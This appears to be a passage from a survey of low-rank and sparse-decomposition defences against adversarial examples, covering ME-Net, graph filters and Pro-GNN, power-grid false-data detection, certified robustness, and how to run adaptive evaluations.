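Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack by averaging the gradient over 40 masks at each step. ME-Net draws a new random mask each time it processes an image, so a gradient computed with one mask depends partly on which pixels that mask happened to delete. The original tests repeated the whole attack several times, but each step still used a single mask.

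Averaging the gradient over many random masks can make an attack much more effective. Suppose the true slope of the loss at some entry is 1, and the mask adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single mask then gives the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging over 40 masks reduces the noise to 0.47 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. If all entries behave like this, the single-mask attack achieves about 26% of the possible increase in the loss per step, and the averaged attack achieves about 96%. In this example, the randomness slows the single-mask attack but doesn't make the classifier much safer against an attacker who averages.

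Combining the retested defence with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone, which gives the same network over 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training had the same weakness as the one used for testing, so the classifier never learned from the worst cases.

The retest also showed that most of the slight robustness that remained came from training the classifier on masked images. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier by itself, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier usually falls to zero. The preprocessing added at most a few points. In the version with the cut-off, the reconstruction step's output was nearly the same as the masked image, so the test of the nuclear-norm version is better evidence about low-rank reconstruction. Its 13% accuracy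 is only an upper limit, because the group didn't adapt the attack to it any further. Most of the published figures for tensor purifiers come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they could fall in the same way.

### Low-rank filters for graphs

Entezari and colleagues based a defence on their observation about small singular values. Before training, they replace the adjacency matrix and the table of node features with their best rank-10 approximations. The method uses only the low-rank part of the decomposition and does not flag suspicious edges.

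They also give a rule for choosing the rank. If the target node has $d$ neighbours, their version of Nettack makes $d+2$ changes, and the largest singular value of these changes is $\sqrt{d+2}$. A filter of rank $r$ should remove them if

$$\sigma_r>\sqrt{d+2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the weakest singular value that the filter keeps. By their estimate, fewer than 0.4% of the nodes in each of three test graphs have too many neighbours for a rank of 10. The table shows the share of target nodes that the network classified correctly. LowBlow is the group's own attack, which shifts Nettack's changes into the strong components.

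| Attack and defence | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PoliticalBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| No attack, filter | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| Nettack, no filter | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Nettack, filter | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| LowBlow, no filter | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| LowBlow, filter | 31% | 35% | 38% |

LowBlow cuts the filter's benefit on CiteSeer by about half. Entezari and colleagues argue that a defender would notice this attack because it changes the graph's degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have each number of neighbours. When they kept only changes that preserve this distribution, the attack again fell in the weak components, which the filter removes. They conclude that an unnoticeable attack must be high-rank.

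Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, dispute the test because LowBlow produces a matrix full of fractions, which doesn't correspond to adding and removing edges. They also consider the distribution of neighbours an arbitrary criterion, and cite earlier research which found that having to preserve it barely hinders an attacker. Their own attacks only add or remove edges, but are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

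The filter was tested on a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and seven classes. The attacker could change 2.5% of the edges (about 127) before training or 5% (about 253) afterwards, and aimed to mislead the network on the whole test set. Accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would give 14%.

A small graph shows why the rule for choosing the rank fails. Suppose one hub has edges to nine other nodes, and an eleventh node has no edges. The adjacency matrix has rank two, with both singular values equal to 3. An attacker adds one edge, a change whose largest singular value is 1, so by the rule, a rank-two filter should remove it. If the edge joins two of the outer nodes, the filter reduces its matrix entry from 1 to 0.22. But if it joins the hub to the eleventh node, the graph is still a hub with spokes and its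 matrix still has rank two, so the filter keeps the new edge in full.

The rule compares the strength of the change with the strength of the patterns but ignores their directions. In the graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues studied, the strongest patterns are concentrated mostly on a few nodes. Changes at those nodes pass through the filter, and adding edges to nodes with many neighbours was particularly effective. The low-rank part therefore violates incoherence, which the recovery theorems require. With ten patterns and 2,485 nodes, the average squared row length of $U$ is 0.004, whereas the hub's row in the small graph has the largest possible value, 1.

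Another graph defence, Pro-GNN, comes closer to robust PCA. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as learning a clean graph and a classifier together, on the assumption that clean graphs are sparse and low-rank and that neighbouring nodes have similar features. During training, Pro-GNN shrinks the singular values of the learned adjacency matrix, then its individual entries. Because both operations apply to the same matrix, the result is a single graph that is both sparse and low-rank. Principal component pursuit instead produces a sum $L+S$, in which $S$ could reveal tampering.

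Mujkanovic and colleagues found Pro-GNN harder to attack than the filter, but Pro-GNN also lost much of its reported robustness. Leaving the low-rank penalty out of the models they used to search for perturbations did not weaken the attack, so the penalty probably gave little protection. They tested seven defences, chosen to represent 49 published ones. Measured robustness fell by about 40% on average, and almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended network.

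A newer benchmark doesn't settle the matter. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with the same tuning and data splits for all methods, and found that the choice of target nodes can distort the results. The usual selection, which Entezari and colleagues also used, includes few nodes with many neighbours. Such nodes are normally harder to attack, but the rule from Entezari's group predicts that the low-rank filter will fail at them.

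Some defences look strong in the benchmark. On the Cora graph, when one edge was changed after training, the most successful attack misled an ordinary network on 32% of the targets. The figure was 8% for GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. But Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks built around a defence's mechanism, because they assume that neither side knows the other's method. Their results therefore apply to attackers with limited knowledge and don't contradict the 2023 findings.

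### Sensor readings in a power grid

Power grids fit the low-rank plus sparse model better. Sensors called phasor measurement units record voltages and currents many times a second. In a table with one row per moment and one column per measurement, the columns resemble each other because the whole grid responds to the same changes in supply and demand. An attacker who controls a few sensors corrupts only a few columns.

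Grid operators already check whether the readings at each moment are consistent with the laws of electricity. A carefully coordinated set of false readings can pass this check, and engineers call such an attack unobservable. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Successive "Unobservable" Cyber Data Attacks in Power Systems Through Matrix Decomposition*, look for these attacks by examining many moments together. Their detector solves

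$$\min_{L,C}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_j\|C_j\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+CW^T=M$$

This is Outlier Pursuit with an added known matrix $W$, which describes how the measurements depend on the voltages at different points of the grid. Each column of $C$ represents a false voltage at one point over time. If five measurements depend on that voltage, the attacker has to falsify all five consistently, but a single nonzero column of $C$ is enough to describe the attack. Unlike the purifiers and graph filters above, this method computes a sparse part and uses it to identify what the attacker changed.

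Gao and colleagues prove that the method identifies the attack under conditions similar to those for Outlier Pursuit. One condition is that the corrupted columns lie outside the space spanned by the clean data. For a grid, the false readings must vary over time in a way that no combination of the genuine readings could produce. The method worked on synthetic data and on real measurements from central New York, but later work found attacks that it misses.

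Before an attack, the defender can check whether the clean measurements have low rank, but can't check whether the false readings will fall outside the span of those measurements. An adaptive attacker has a reason to keep the false readings inside that span.

### Certified low-dimensional representations

An attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might lower the result. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, so it holds even against attackers who know everything about the defence. Liu and colleagues name *Adversarial Robustness via Robust Low Rank Representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) as one line of work that uses low-rank data for certification.

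Their approach builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry and the winning label has probability $p$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. This is much less than 1.74, the length of the standard 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image. To certify a length of 1.74 at the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.36, more than the entire brightness range.

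A low-dimensional representation lets the classifier tolerate more noise. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical length of 13.9 over 3,072 entries. Projecting the noisy image onto 200 fixed patterns before classifying it reduces this to about 3.5, while an image that fits the patterns well keeps most of its content. The formula for $R$ still holds because the projection counts as part of the classifier. Awasthi and colleagues report better guarantees than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

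Obtaining the guarantee still lowers accuracy on clean images, because projection and noise both remove detail. More noise doesn't always increase the certified size. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.7, $R$ falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

For attacks that cap the change in each entry, the certificate needs another quantity, the greatest length that a projected change can have when no entry exceeds 1. Call it $B$. A certified length $R$ then covers every change of up to $R/B$ per entry. For a projection $P$ onto $k$ patterns in $d$ dimensions,

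$$\sqrt{k}\le B\le\sqrt{d}$$

With 200 patterns and 3,072 entries, $B$ lies between 14.1 and 55.4. A certified length of 0.5 would therefore cover changes in every entry up to a limit between 2.3/255 and 9/255, depending on $B$.

For pixels, the lower figure is the realistic one. Photographs differ in overall brightness, so a good set of patterns will include uniform brightening. The projection then leaves a change of 1 in every entry at its full length of 55.4, so it doesn't improve the conversion. Awasthi and colleagues state their improved guarantee for changes measured in the representation, where the cap applies to pattern coefficients instead of pixels. If the system keeps 200 of 3,072 coefficients unchanged and drops the others, $B$ is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1. But the standard benchmarks cap the change to each pixel, so the two kinds of guarantee aren't comparable.

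These certificates concern the label. Detecting tampering requires a different guarantee, that every successful attack raises the score enough to cross the threshold. The score is the distance between an image and a fixed set of patterns, and it can't change by more than the length of the perturbation. This bound shows only that a small attack won't raise the score by much. No guarantee of detection is possible for attacks made only of those patterns, because they leave the distance unchanged.

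### What a convincing test must contain

Without a certificate, the evidence for a defence is only as strong as the attempts to break it. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, so the quality of such an evaluation matters more than whether one was done.

The attack has to target the whole system, including the decomposition, the classifier and the threshold. An attack on a detector should count as successful only if it fools the classifier without raising an alarm, with the false positive rate fixed beforehand. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean inputs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so supporting a claimed rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean inputs with no alarms.

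The attack's objective also affects the result. Tramèr and colleagues retested a set of detectors, one for each class, whose original evaluation they considered careful. The original attack used part of its budget on detectors that did not affect the decision. A new attack that focused on the relevant detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. The same mistake is easy to make with a detector based on $L+S$, because an attack may try to make all of $S$ small when it only has to keep the score below the threshold.

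Several checks can reveal a weak attack without anyone inventing a better one:

- An attack that knows the defence should do at least as well as one that doesn't. ME-Net's two tailored attacks failed this check.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. A test of a speech-recognition defence failed this check, and the retest fooled the system every time with hardly more distortion than it needed without the defence.
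- More steps or new starting points should make little difference to the result.
- If the defence is random, each step should average over that randomness.

An evaluation of a low-rank plus sparse detector also needs to compare the size of $S$ with simpler scores, such as the distance from ordinary PCA patterns, and to repeat the test without the decomposition. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the decomposition helps. Such comparisons changed how effective ME-Net appeared, first when its classifier was tested alone and again when ME-Net was compared with adversarial training without it. Ngo and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for attacks, after their deliberately simple baseline proved competitive with more complex methods.

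A standard collection of attacked inputs is a useful first test, but it is not sufficient. Mujkanovic and colleagues published such a collection for graphs and warn that the low-rank filter would partly pass the test if the collection left out the graphs made specifically against that filter. They took about three days to develop a first working attack on the filter, which is a reasonable amount of work to expect from a defence's designers. They also recommend reporting the strongest attack found at every budget, because a single budget may favour the defence.

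A test of a decomposition-based detector should include corruption that lies in the span of the clean data, repeats across many columns, or changes every entry slightly, since the recovery theorems don't cover these cases. The designers should also fix the rank, the weight $\lambda$ and the arrangement of the table before the attack begins, and tell the attacker all three. If the system relearns its normal pattern from incoming data, the attacker must also be able to send data while it relearns.
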